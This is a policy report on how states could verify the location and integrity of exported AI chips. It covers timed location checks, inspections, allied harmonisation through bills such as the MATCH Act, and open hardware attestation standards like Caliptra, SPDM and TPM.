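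However, it would need supervised access to every chip before the chip entered service. Tee and Happel have not shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, or that nobody could simulate them. Each reading also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would add 2,900 km of uncertainty to the distance.

### Inspections and company statements

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection and timed location checks as equally effective, but inspection is more intrusive and needs far more labour. Under an American mandate, the buyer would send its inventory to BIS or a BIS-accredited auditor, although no accreditation system exists yet. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the records, test whether the equipment worked, and file their report in a BIS database.

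A second state could trust the result only if its own inspectors took part, helped choose the sample, and kept their own copy of the findings. MIRI suggests international visits modeled on those under START, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks such visits could begin almost immediately with existing technology, but they would require a closer and more detailed agreement than remote checks.

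Inspection still depends partly on the chipmaker. Smugglers can fake serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a chip's identity by switching it on and checking its signature, which would again rely on the maker's certificate.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose picking chips at random and requiring their owners to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The burden would be modest. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. A second state could join fairly easily if it were allowed to choose some of the chips and examine them at its own embassy.

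A company attestation is cheaper but much weaker, because it relies on the American government's power to punish a false statement. A second state has no such power over a company outside its jurisdiction, so it would need the right to see the company's records, an auditor it trusted, and penalties it could enforce. An ally might obtain these through a cloud company's local subsidiary. A rival would have little reason to accept an American company's word about American chips.

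### What a second state could learn from its own servers

Spain could check the location of chip 4711, the Lisbon chip from the earlier example, without relying on Nvidia's servers. Suppose a Spanish server in Madrid sends the chip its own random number and receives a valid signature 7 milliseconds later. If Spain trusts the certificate and believes that nobody has copied the key, it knows that the chip was within 700 km of Madrid at that moment, without having to trust an American server, clock or database.

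Spain would still need cooperation from the data centre, whose firewall would have to let in messages from Madrid, and from Nvidia, whose firmware would have to respond to a Spanish server. If Nvidia wrote the firmware to respond only to its own servers, Spain could not make the check.

Copies of the signed replies that Nvidia's servers received would be a poor substitute. Spain could use a copy to confirm that chip 4711 had signed a particular number, but the server measures the delay and the chip does not sign it, so Spain would have to trust Nvidia about the timing.

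Two states can learn more about a chip's location by combining their measurements. Each measurement gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, which places the chip within a circle around that server. A slow Spanish reading therefore does not contradict a fast American one. If both are sound, the chip lies where the circles overlap. If two fast readings taken at the same time produce circles that do not overlap, someone has misreported a time or a server's position, or two devices hold the same key. Either state could notice this if they exchanged readings.

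Combining all the readings into one estimate would be riskier. Control of a third of the servers was enough to shift a location by about 700 km, and if two rival states each ran half, a dishonest one would have more than that. Each state would do better to base its conclusions on its own readings and use the other's as leads. Alpay and Alpay's use of RIPE Atlas offers a partial alternative, because anyone can retrieve the public measurements and repeat the calculation. But even a public network needs checking, as the device that reported an impossible time shows.

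A host country may not want foreign servers to learn where its chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a secure device could measure its own distance from the servers and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would keep the location private, but the second state's check would be less independent because that state would be trusting the device's calculation instead of its own clock.

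Spain's servers would not show what chip 4711 was computing. They also could not detect chips that were switched off or missing from the list of certificates, or a false certificate that the maker had issued for a device that only imitated a chip.

The coverage would also be one-sided, because the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States. Even if the US government let China run its own landmark servers and time the replies of Nvidia chips in Lisbon, chips in Virginia would not have to respond to those servers.

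## How could allied chip-producing states adopt the same requirements?

Harmonisation means that several states adopt requirements similar enough for one mechanism to satisfy them all. If the United States, Taiwan and the European Union all required the same location check, Nvidia could write one version of its firmware for all three, and no single government could end the requirement everywhere by changing its own law. Congress has not yet passed a chip security mandate for allies to match, but the Netherlands and Japan have been bringing their controls on chipmaking machines closer to the American ones since 2023. Their experience is the best available guide to how allies might align rules on chips.

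### Whose consent would a common requirement need?

Different allies hold different parts of the supply chain, and each part gives its government a different kind of influence.

| Part of the supply chain | Main suppliers | What they could do for a common requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Write the firmware and install the mechanism |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Count the chips made for each designer, and refuse orders for chips without a mechanism |
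| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Report memory sales, as a check on the number of chips |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron and Nikon (Japan) | Withhold machines and repairs from a chipmaker that ignores the rule |

The United States can require a mechanism in Nvidia's chips on its own, but to cover chips designed by foreign companies it needs its allies' help or a way to compel it. Because TSMC dominates fabrication, a Taiwanese law against exporting AI chips without a mechanism would cover most of the advanced AI chips made outside China, whoever designed them. South Korea's participation would matter too, because Samsung also makes advanced chips for other companies, and designers could move their orders there to avoid the mechanism.

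Dutch and Japanese influence works more slowly. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern the chipmaker gives it, so ASML cannot put a mechanism in a chip, and existing factories already have their machines. Governments of countries that only buy chips also have some influence, since a data centre in Germany, for example, must let a landmark server's messages through its firewall.

### Parallel national rules

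Each ally could pass its own law using the same definitions. Export controls on chipmaking equipment developed in roughly this way. The United States restricted sales of the equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licensing rules in 2023.

The United States then adjusted its rules to those of its allies. In October 2023 BIS, the American export-control agency, added more machines to its controls, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that BIS also moved some controls into broader equipment categories because it expected other countries to adopt them eventually. The title of another American rule, from September 2024, included the phrase "Consistent With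 Controls Implemented by International Partners", as quoted in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comments on GAAFET IFR* (2024).

The rules still differ on repairs. American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The difference matters because these machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines could stop working within a year without maintenance, but it doubts this because Chinese engineers already do most of the servicing.

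Rules on chips could diverge in a similar way. If two states require a weekly location check, but one investigates a missed check after two days and the other after three months, smugglers will send their chips through the slower state.

Some allies and trading partners already regulate AI chips through permits, which control who may ship a chip but do not require it to have a way to verify its location later. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. Taiwan requires its companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Singapore has prosecuted men accused of lying to server suppliers about where the servers would end up. Japan, South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on lists of goods that need an export licence.

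### An agreement among suppliers

States usually agree on such lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member group that coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. Each member then writes the agreed items into its own law. China and Taiwan are not members.

Wassenaar's members share control of its control list, which is more than any American proposal for AI chips offers. But each member makes its own licensing decisions, and Wassenaar does not carry out inspections. Its consensus rule also allows a state to block a control aimed partly at itself, which is one reason the United States and its partners have turned to parallel national rules.

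A smaller group of suppliers could use a different voting rule. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands required four votes out of five to change a common definition, no member could make or block a change alone. The United States would have to accept that the other four could outvote it, and no American bill so far provides for that.

Pax Silica, an American-led grouping launched in December 2025, includes some of the relevant chip-producing states. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, which covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. The declaration is a political statement about securing supply and protecting sensitive technology, and it does not require chip security mechanisms. Membership has also not guaranteed equal treatment. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed new licence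 requirements on chips going to Singapore and left Israeli chip designers out of its most convenient category.

### American rules applied abroad

Washington can also regulate foreign goods directly through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, the rule covers a foreign-made product, even one with no American parts, if it was directly produced with American software or technology, or if a factory made it with essential equipment derived from American technology. Because TSMC relies on American equipment and design software, a chip it makes for a European customer can need an American licence. BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

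The Commerce Department used this reach again in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that AI chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

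The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting another senior American official, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

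A factory anywhere in the world needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS classes the chips' designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of countries can be authorized. One of those groups largely follows Wassenaar membership. Israel is in neither group, so when an Israeli company orders AI chips from TSMC, either the company needs individual approval from BIS or TSMC needs a licence.

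These rules cover licences, customers and reports, and do not require any chip security mechanism. But the Commerce Department could later make a mechanism one of the conditions for easier treatment. Other countries would then have a strong reason to adopt the American design, even though they would have no vote on what it contained.

#### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would use the same power to pressure the Netherlands and Japan. It covers chipmaking machines and their servicing, not the security features of chips. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the version introduced in April 2026 gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions before the United States applied its own to their companies' products. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks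 To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version keeps the 150 days and allows an extension of up to 90 days.

The House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows 240 days and an extension of up to 60. American officials would start negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law, and within 90 days they would identify the machines and Chinese factories that matter most. By day 120 they would tell Congress which allies had not yet adopted the controls. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had complied or name those that had not. The Commerce Department would then impose American controls on equipment from the countries named.

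If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate version and until 28 August under the House version, before any extension.

An ally could write its rules differently as long as they had the "same practical effect" as the American ones. This test is useful because it depends on how officials apply a law rather than on its wording. But only American officials would decide whether an ally met it. They could lift the American controls once an ally complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own, even if it had done so only by granting licences more freely. The Netherlands, for example, could not relax its own law without American agreement. The House text gives allies no similar power over American policy.

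Supporters have evidence that the looser approach leaves gaps. A congressional investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, which opposes the bill in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. ChinaTalk also argues that the present arrangement is unfair because foreign companies earn money from servicing work that American law forbids their American competitors to do.

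The Dutch government opposes the bill. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country is responsible for its own export controls and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). On 25 November Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping it, Zhang reports. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained of a double standard because Washington wants to stop European machine sales while letting American companies sell some AI chips to China. Germany has also objected to the bill.

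ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a complete ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). He also argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines.

By November the Senate's defence bill contained both the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had given technical comments on MATCH without endorsing it. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled support for the package of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise MATCH with President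 Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

In the dispute, the Netherlands agreed to restrict some machines but resisted when Washington tried to set the deadline and judge the result. Allies could also resist a demand to adopt an American location check for chips within 150 days, especially if the check sent information about their data centres to the United States.

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each state runs its own checks and accepts the others' results. If a Japanese agency confirmed that a chip was in Osaka, BIS would treat the chip as checked.

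About thirty governments already accept one another's security certificates for computer products, up to a set level of assurance, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A similar arrangement for chips could let a laboratory in one member state test a mechanism for all of them. It would be harder for states to accept one another's location findings, because a certificate describes a type of product, whereas a location finding concerns one chip at one moment and can be out of date the next day.

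The equipment controls are a closer example, though it concerns licences. According to Amuse on X, ASML told its shareholders in September 2024 that the Dutch government would take over licensing for two of its machines from the US government because the Netherlands had updated its own controls. The US government gave up direct control of those exports once it was satisfied with Dutch law.

That recognition ran in one direction, as it would under MATCH, where American officials judge allied controls. For recognition to be mutual, Japan would also need the power to reject an American finding. The two governments would need the same limits on reply times and missed checks, a procedure for suspending recognition after a serious failure, and the right to audit each other's agencies so that neither had to rely on the other's word.

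Mutual recognition would also leave both agencies dependent on the certificates and firmware that Nvidia signs, even if each ran its own landmark servers.

### Would allied rules reduce dependence or harden a bloc?

The best reason for allied rules is that they could outlast a change in American policy. Recent American decisions to sell H200s to China show how quickly that policy can change. If Taiwan and the European Union had their own mandates, an American waiver would not remove the mechanism from chips made in Taiwan or installed in Europe. But the allied laws would have to set their own requirements. If Taiwan's law merely adopted whatever the Commerce Department required, one American decision would change the rules in both places.

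Matching rules in allied countries could also make it harder for buyers to avoid the checks by switching suppliers. Companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel might advertise their chips as free of American tracking, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank analysis of the original Chip Security Act. The analysis compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan to give the government access to encrypted communications, which led European and Asian companies to market alternatives. It also cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because of concerns about American control through software.

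If all those countries had the same requirement, none of their companies could attract buyers by offering chips without it. Buyers could still turn to Chinese chips, but China's limited production currently makes this difficult for large orders, and the MATCH Act is meant to keep that production limited. The Act's equipment controls and a chip security mandate would therefore support each other commercially. They conflict politically, however, because restrictions designed to hold back China's chip industry give Beijing a reason to distrust any verification scheme run by the same governments.

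In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned plans to put the chip bills in the defence bill and accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An embassy would probably object to any such bill, so the statement is weak evidence of how China would respond to a different arrangement.

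An allied bloc's system might nevertheless be harder to open to China than a single country's programme. Washington could change its own rule alone, but if ten governments had built a shared system around keeping chips out of China, all ten might have to agree to the change, and some would have companies that profited from China's exclusion.

Allies could also make the system more acceptable to China. The Dutch and German governments have their own commercial interests in China, and Berendsen's statement in Beijing shows that they do not always side with Washington. A body in which they had real votes would look less like an American enforcement agency. But their membership would do little to reassure China if they had joined under threat of American penalties and had no power to change the rules.

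### Data and cost

A shared system would create a data-protection problem that an equipment ban does not. Under the November rule, foreign data centres are already expected to tell exporters whether Chinese companies own or control their customers. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record each chip's location and current user. Serial numbers are not normally personal data, but customer records may include people's names, and a list of chip locations may reveal trade secrets or military sites. European governments would have to find a legal basis for sending this information abroad, and passing it to ten foreign governments would be harder to justify than passing it to one.

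One option is to keep the detailed records in the country where the chips are. Portugal, for example, could keep the address and user of each chip in Lisbon and share only the total number of chips and details of any that had failed a check. The other members would need the right to inspect a sample of the full records, because otherwise Portugal could report a false total without being detected.

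Companies have reason to favour a common requirement because it would cost them less. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and says that major design changes usually take two to three years. If Japan and the European Union demanded different hardware features, Nvidia might have to pay for two designs. One software requirement would be far cheaper. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, check that a mechanism is feasible before Congress mandates it, and that the United States work with allies on aligned standards. It also favours voluntary checks that reward honest buyers with easier access. Such checks would avoid much of the resistance that MATCH has met, but smugglers would opt out of them.

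### What would an allied body need in order to admit a rival later?

An allied body would first need a neutral definition of the chips and conduct its rules cover. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the test is whether a chip has gone to an embargoed country, which includes China. China could never comply with that rule on its own territory. A rule that every chip above a certain performance must be at its declared location could apply equally in Shanghai, Osaka and Virginia. It would have to cover both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, whether exported or used domestically.

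A shared registry would then let members compare what factories produced with what data centres hold. Suppose factories report 1,000,000 covered chips in a year. If members can account for 940,000 in data centres, 30,000 in warehouses and 20,000 scrapped, 10,000 are missing. Allies could do this count among themselves with figures from TSMC and the memory makers. If China joined, it would have to report production at its own factories, and the other members would need a way to check the figure. China's existing stock would be another problem, since nobody outside the country has a complete count of it.

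Joint inspection should apply to the founding members from the start. If Japanese inspectors could visit a data centre in Virginia and American inspectors could visit one in Osaka, the body could test its rules for sampling, secrecy and disputes before a rival joined. The United States would also struggle to persuade China to accept inspections if it had refused them from Japan.

The allies would also have to decide early what status Taiwan would have in an allied chip body. A common requirement would have to include Taiwan because TSMC is based there, but Beijing would object to joining a body that treated Taiwan as a sovereign state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory" weeks after China joined in December 2001. An allied chip body could admit Taiwan on similar terms at its founding. If it called every participant a state,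 it might have to renegotiate Taiwan's status before China would discuss joining.

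## Can chip makers in different countries build to one open specification?

With an open specification, Nvidia and Huawei could build chips that support the same checks even if their governments never joined the same body. Companies in rival countries already share many technical standards. For example, a Chinese phone can join an American Wi-Fi network because both follow the same published rules. But a verification standard must also give a suspicious government enough evidence to believe a chip's reports, which a Wi-Fi standard doesn't have to do.

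### Specification, implementation and proof

A specification describes what a device must do, such as which messages it must answer and in what format. It is open if anyone may read it and build to it. Two companies can follow the same open specification with different circuits and keep both designs secret. In an open implementation, the designers also publish the circuit designs and firmware code.

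Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger chips, and its specification and implementation are both open. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022. That October, the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, released version 0.5 of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a group for open-source chip design, released the circuit code, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

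Publishing a design does not prove that a particular chip matches it, because a factory could add a hidden circuit that no buyer would notice. Firmware is easier to check, since an expert can compile the published code and compare its fingerprint with the one the chip reports. To check the circuits, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph it. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

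Even a genuine Caliptra block depends on the circuits around it. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), another part of the chip sends fingerprints of the chip's firmware to Caliptra at startup. If a dishonest chipmaker designed that part to send the fingerprint of approved firmware while the chip ran something else, Caliptra would put a valid signature on a false statement.

### What a common specification would fix

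For inspectors to check chip 4711 in Lisbon and a Huawei chip in Shanghai with the same software, both chips would have to prove their identity in the same way, sign statements in the same format and answer the same timed location challenge. The specification would also need rules for accepting firmware updates, a list of events that each chip must log, and conformance tests, which check whether a product follows the specification.

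Engineers have already written standards for much of this. DICE, from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group, covers identity. When a chip starts, it derives a new secret from a secret fixed at the factory and the fingerprint of the first firmware it will run. That firmware does the same for the next layer. If someone alters one layer, all the secrets and keys derived from it change, and the old certificates no longer match.

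SPDM, from another industry body called DMTF, sets out the messages one component uses to ask another for its certificates and signed measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes the wider system in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It distinguishes the device that makes a claim, the party that checks it, the supplier of the expected values and the party that relies on the result. The model does not assume a particular type of processor, but the document is informational, not a formal standard.

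The IETF model is useful for joint governance because it lets one party supply the expected values and another compare the chip's measurements with them. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia does both. Under the IETF model, a Spanish agency could make the comparison itself, using values that Nvidia published in a common format.

IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a 2026 draft of CoRIM, a common format for sharing a device's expected values. Wei Pan, whom the 2023 architecture lists as a Huawei employee, co-wrote the draft, and Nvidia already uses CoRIM for its network devices. Rival companies can therefore cooperate on the format of evidence, but the certificates for Nvidia's devices still come from its own identity service.

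Google and AMD engineers have proposed a way to reduce that dependence. The specification, described in the programme for OCP's October 2026 summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026), would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The engineers expect SPDM version 1.5 to include it. A second state might use the same method to certify chips itself, but when it enrolled a chip, it would still have to trust the maker's original certificate unless its inspectors had watched the chip being made or had another way to recognise it.

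| What the specification would fix | What already exists | What rivals would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | DICE, Caliptra | Who certifies each chip |
| Signed statements | SPDM, the IETF architecture, CoRIM | Which facts a chip must report |
| Location challenge | SPDM's signed replies to random numbers | Timing rules, and whose servers a chip must answer |
| Firmware updates | Caliptra's checks that the maker and owner have approved the code | Who else must sign an update |
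| Logs | A proposed public log of server firmware, in which nobody can delete entries | Which events a chip records, and who may read them |
| Conformance tests | OCP security audits, American government cryptography tests | Which laboratories both sides accept |

### Who controls Caliptra

Anyone can attend Caliptra's meetings, contribute to the design after signing an agreement, and build it into a chip. But major technical decisions need the votes of three of its four founding companies, all of which are American. A Chinese company can propose a change but cannot vote on it. The founding companies also decide who may use the Caliptra trademark.

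Chinese organisations take part in the wider CHIPS Alliance. CHIPS Alliance's *Members* lists VeriSilicon, a Shanghai chip-design company, at the highest membership level. It also lists the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm. An undated version of the list has Alibaba at the highest level too. These memberships do not show that any of the organisations uses Caliptra.

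The licence lets a Chinese chipmaker copy, change and build the design without asking permission. This protects China from losing access to the published code, but a modified copy could become so different from the original that the same inspection software would no longer work on both.

OpenTitan is another open root of trust. Google started the project, and lowRISC, a British non-profit company, manages it. As with Caliptra, rivals can inspect and adapt the design, and lowRISC also helps test Caliptra's circuits.

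### Which AI chips support these standards?

Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips can attest to their identity and condition for confidential computing, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, but Fleet Intelligence does not yet support Hopper. Nvidia has extended confidential computing to whole racks of chips in its newer Vera Rubin systems.

Some of these features are already in use in China. Alibaba Cloud's *構建異構機密計算環境*, a February 2026 guide to its confidential-computing service, describes using SPDM to set up an encrypted channel between a processor and a GPU. The GPU is evidently made by Nvidia, since it uses the company's NVLink connection technology. The arrangement protects customers' data from the cloud operator and does not report to any government.

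Support for Caliptra is harder to establish. Google was putting it in its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in processors, GPUs and storage drives, according to Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon*. After the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis expected Google and Microsoft to require it in almost every chip they bought for their data centres (*Caliptra*). Microsoft's blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) claims "broad adoption" but names no AI chip. AMD helped found the project, but AMD (2026) advertises secure start-up and encrypted links for its new MI400 chips without naming Caliptra. Axiado, a smaller company, says its server security chip contains Caliptra, but that chip is not an AI accelerator.

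Huawei also released open-source attestation software in 2022 for servers that use its Kunpeng processors (Trusted Computing Group, *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing*, 2022). It planned to add DICE later. Attestation for plug-in devices, which include many AI accelerators, was still at an early design stage.

Two years later, *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presented a research design for confidential computing on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei's products have since gained some of this protection. According to Huawei's *Feature Updates* for Kunpeng, a protected software container can run an AI model on a single Ascend card. Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* also covers another accelerator, the MX C500. It is unclear whether either accelerator can sign a statement about itself, or whether Huawei's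 AI chips support SPDM, DICE or Caliptra. An American inspector could not assume that software written for an Nvidia chip would work on an Ascend chip.

### China and the Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the closest precedent for a common root of trust. It is a small security component that holds keys and can sign a record of the software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.2 in 2003, which became an international standard in May 2009.

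China developed its own version, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese algorithms, including SM2, a signature algorithm China published in 2010. By 2012 it had a standard for the TCM's interface, and that November the government issued conformance tests in the National Cryptography Administration's *Trusted computing--Trusted cryptography module interface compliance* (2012).

Chinese law protected the domestic module. As of November 2015, it required state certification for cryptographic hardware sold in China, including TPM chips, and banned the sale of foreign encryption products there, according to ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015).

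TPM 2.0 made it easier to combine the two approaches because a module can use different algorithms within the same technical framework, which Microsoft calls "cryptographic agility". The permitted algorithms include SM2 and two other Chinese ones. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced in June that China was among the countries that had voted for the standard, and the text became available in December.

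China still kept its own module. It issued a new TCM interface standard in December 2020, and in July 2025 its standards agency planned to revise a separate trusted-computing standard for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025). Companies have had to accommodate both systems. One Lenovo server's built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but customers there can add a card with either a TCM or a TPM, according to Lenovo's *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*. Huawei built its 2022 attestation software on the TPM and planned to add support for the TCM.

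An AI chip standard could likewise let American chips sign with American algorithms and Chinese chips with SM2, because inspection software can support both. China's vote for TPM 2.0 suggests that it will support an international standard that allows its own technology. But China also kept its own module, so its vote is weak evidence that it would rely on a foreign-made root of trust in a security agreement.

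### Why openness does not settle trust

A public standard can still contain a hidden weakness. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to work out the keys.

The method used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. Mathematicians can multiply such points by ordinary numbers. The generator kept a secret number *s*, and produced its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Suppose somebody knew a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. They could multiply the point behind the output by *e*:

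*e* × *sQ* = *s* × *eQ* = *sP*.

Anyone who knew *e* could use the generator's output to work out its next secret number and, from that, all its later output. The generator discarded a small part of each output, but an attacker could try all the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Nobody can feasibly calculate *e* from *P* and *Q* alone, but whoever chose the points could have picked *e* first, and the standard did not show how its designers had chosen them.

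Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the problem in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced the weakness deliberately. Nobody has publicly proved that the agency knew *e*.

Publication helped outsiders find the weakness within about a year, but they had no power to remove it. Unexplained choices can also create suspicion even when they are harmless. DES, an older American encryption standard, contained tables of numbers that critics feared hid a deliberate weakness. Its designers later explained that they had chosen the numbers to resist an attack that was not yet publicly known. Rival states would want written reasons for every such choice in an AI chip specification, and a way to force the removal of any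 choice that nobody could justify.

### Three ways to a trusted design

The quickest way to get a trusted design is to review an existing one. Aarne and Petrie expect that any new international body would begin with an imperfect interim standard based on current technology. But companies designed today's security features for commercial customers, not for protection against governments. Companies also hurry to release new chips, which leaves less time for testing. Their security circuits may be too closely tied to the rest of a proprietary chip for another maker to copy.

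Open designs such as Caliptra and OpenTitan avoid some of these problems. Outside firms have formally verified parts of Caliptra, proving mathematically that those parts have certain properties. Reviewers from rival states could repeat the proofs, but they might still worry about a weakness that no proof covered.

Rivals could instead design a new system together. Engineers from each side would have to justify their choices to the others, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography, and formal proofs are less useful there. Rivals could therefore adapt an existing open processor and design a new enclosure for it together.

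If the blocs could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, the part of a flexHEG device that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Data could pass through an American processor and then a Chinese one, both built to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If a backdoor made the American processor produce a false report, the device would lock unless the Chinese one produced the same report. Other countries could trust the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

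Both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A harder problem is that either bloc could shut down the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor disagree. Sending an alert instead of locking the device would reduce this danger, but the device could then not block a forbidden computation by itself.

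Each bloc could also build the enclosure for the chips that the other uses. China and the United States would each have a strong incentive to make an enclosure that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie advise against swapping guarantee processors in this way, because the bloc that made a processor could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips.

Researchers and companies have explored a milder form of redundancy. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes businesses that want to use Intel and AMD processors' security features without relying entirely on the manufacturers' roots of trust. *CCxTrust*, by Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024), combines a processor's root of trust with a separate TPM. The researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that belongs to the CHIPS Alliance. Their work is evidence of interest in combining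 roots of trust, but it does not test whether rival governments would accept each other's parts.

### Overseeing production

Even a jointly approved design needs protection in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that every production site have security cameras and an observer from each major bloc. Chipmaking machines would make a new design only after a representative of the international body had authorised it. The finished processors would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and then be shipped in tamper-evident packaging.

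Inspectors would examine a small random sample more thoroughly. They would try to break into the devices, check that the tamper response worked, and photograph the circuits of some of them. If inspectors test a fraction *p* of all devices and *n* devices are compromised, their chance of testing at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If inspectors test 1 device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that they test none of the compromised ones is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. They therefore have about a 63% chance of testing at least one. Testing 3 in 1,000 raises that chance to 95%.

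| Compromised devices | Chance of testing at least one, at 1 in 1,000 | At 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the test always recognises a bad device. If it misses half of them, the 63% falls to 39%.

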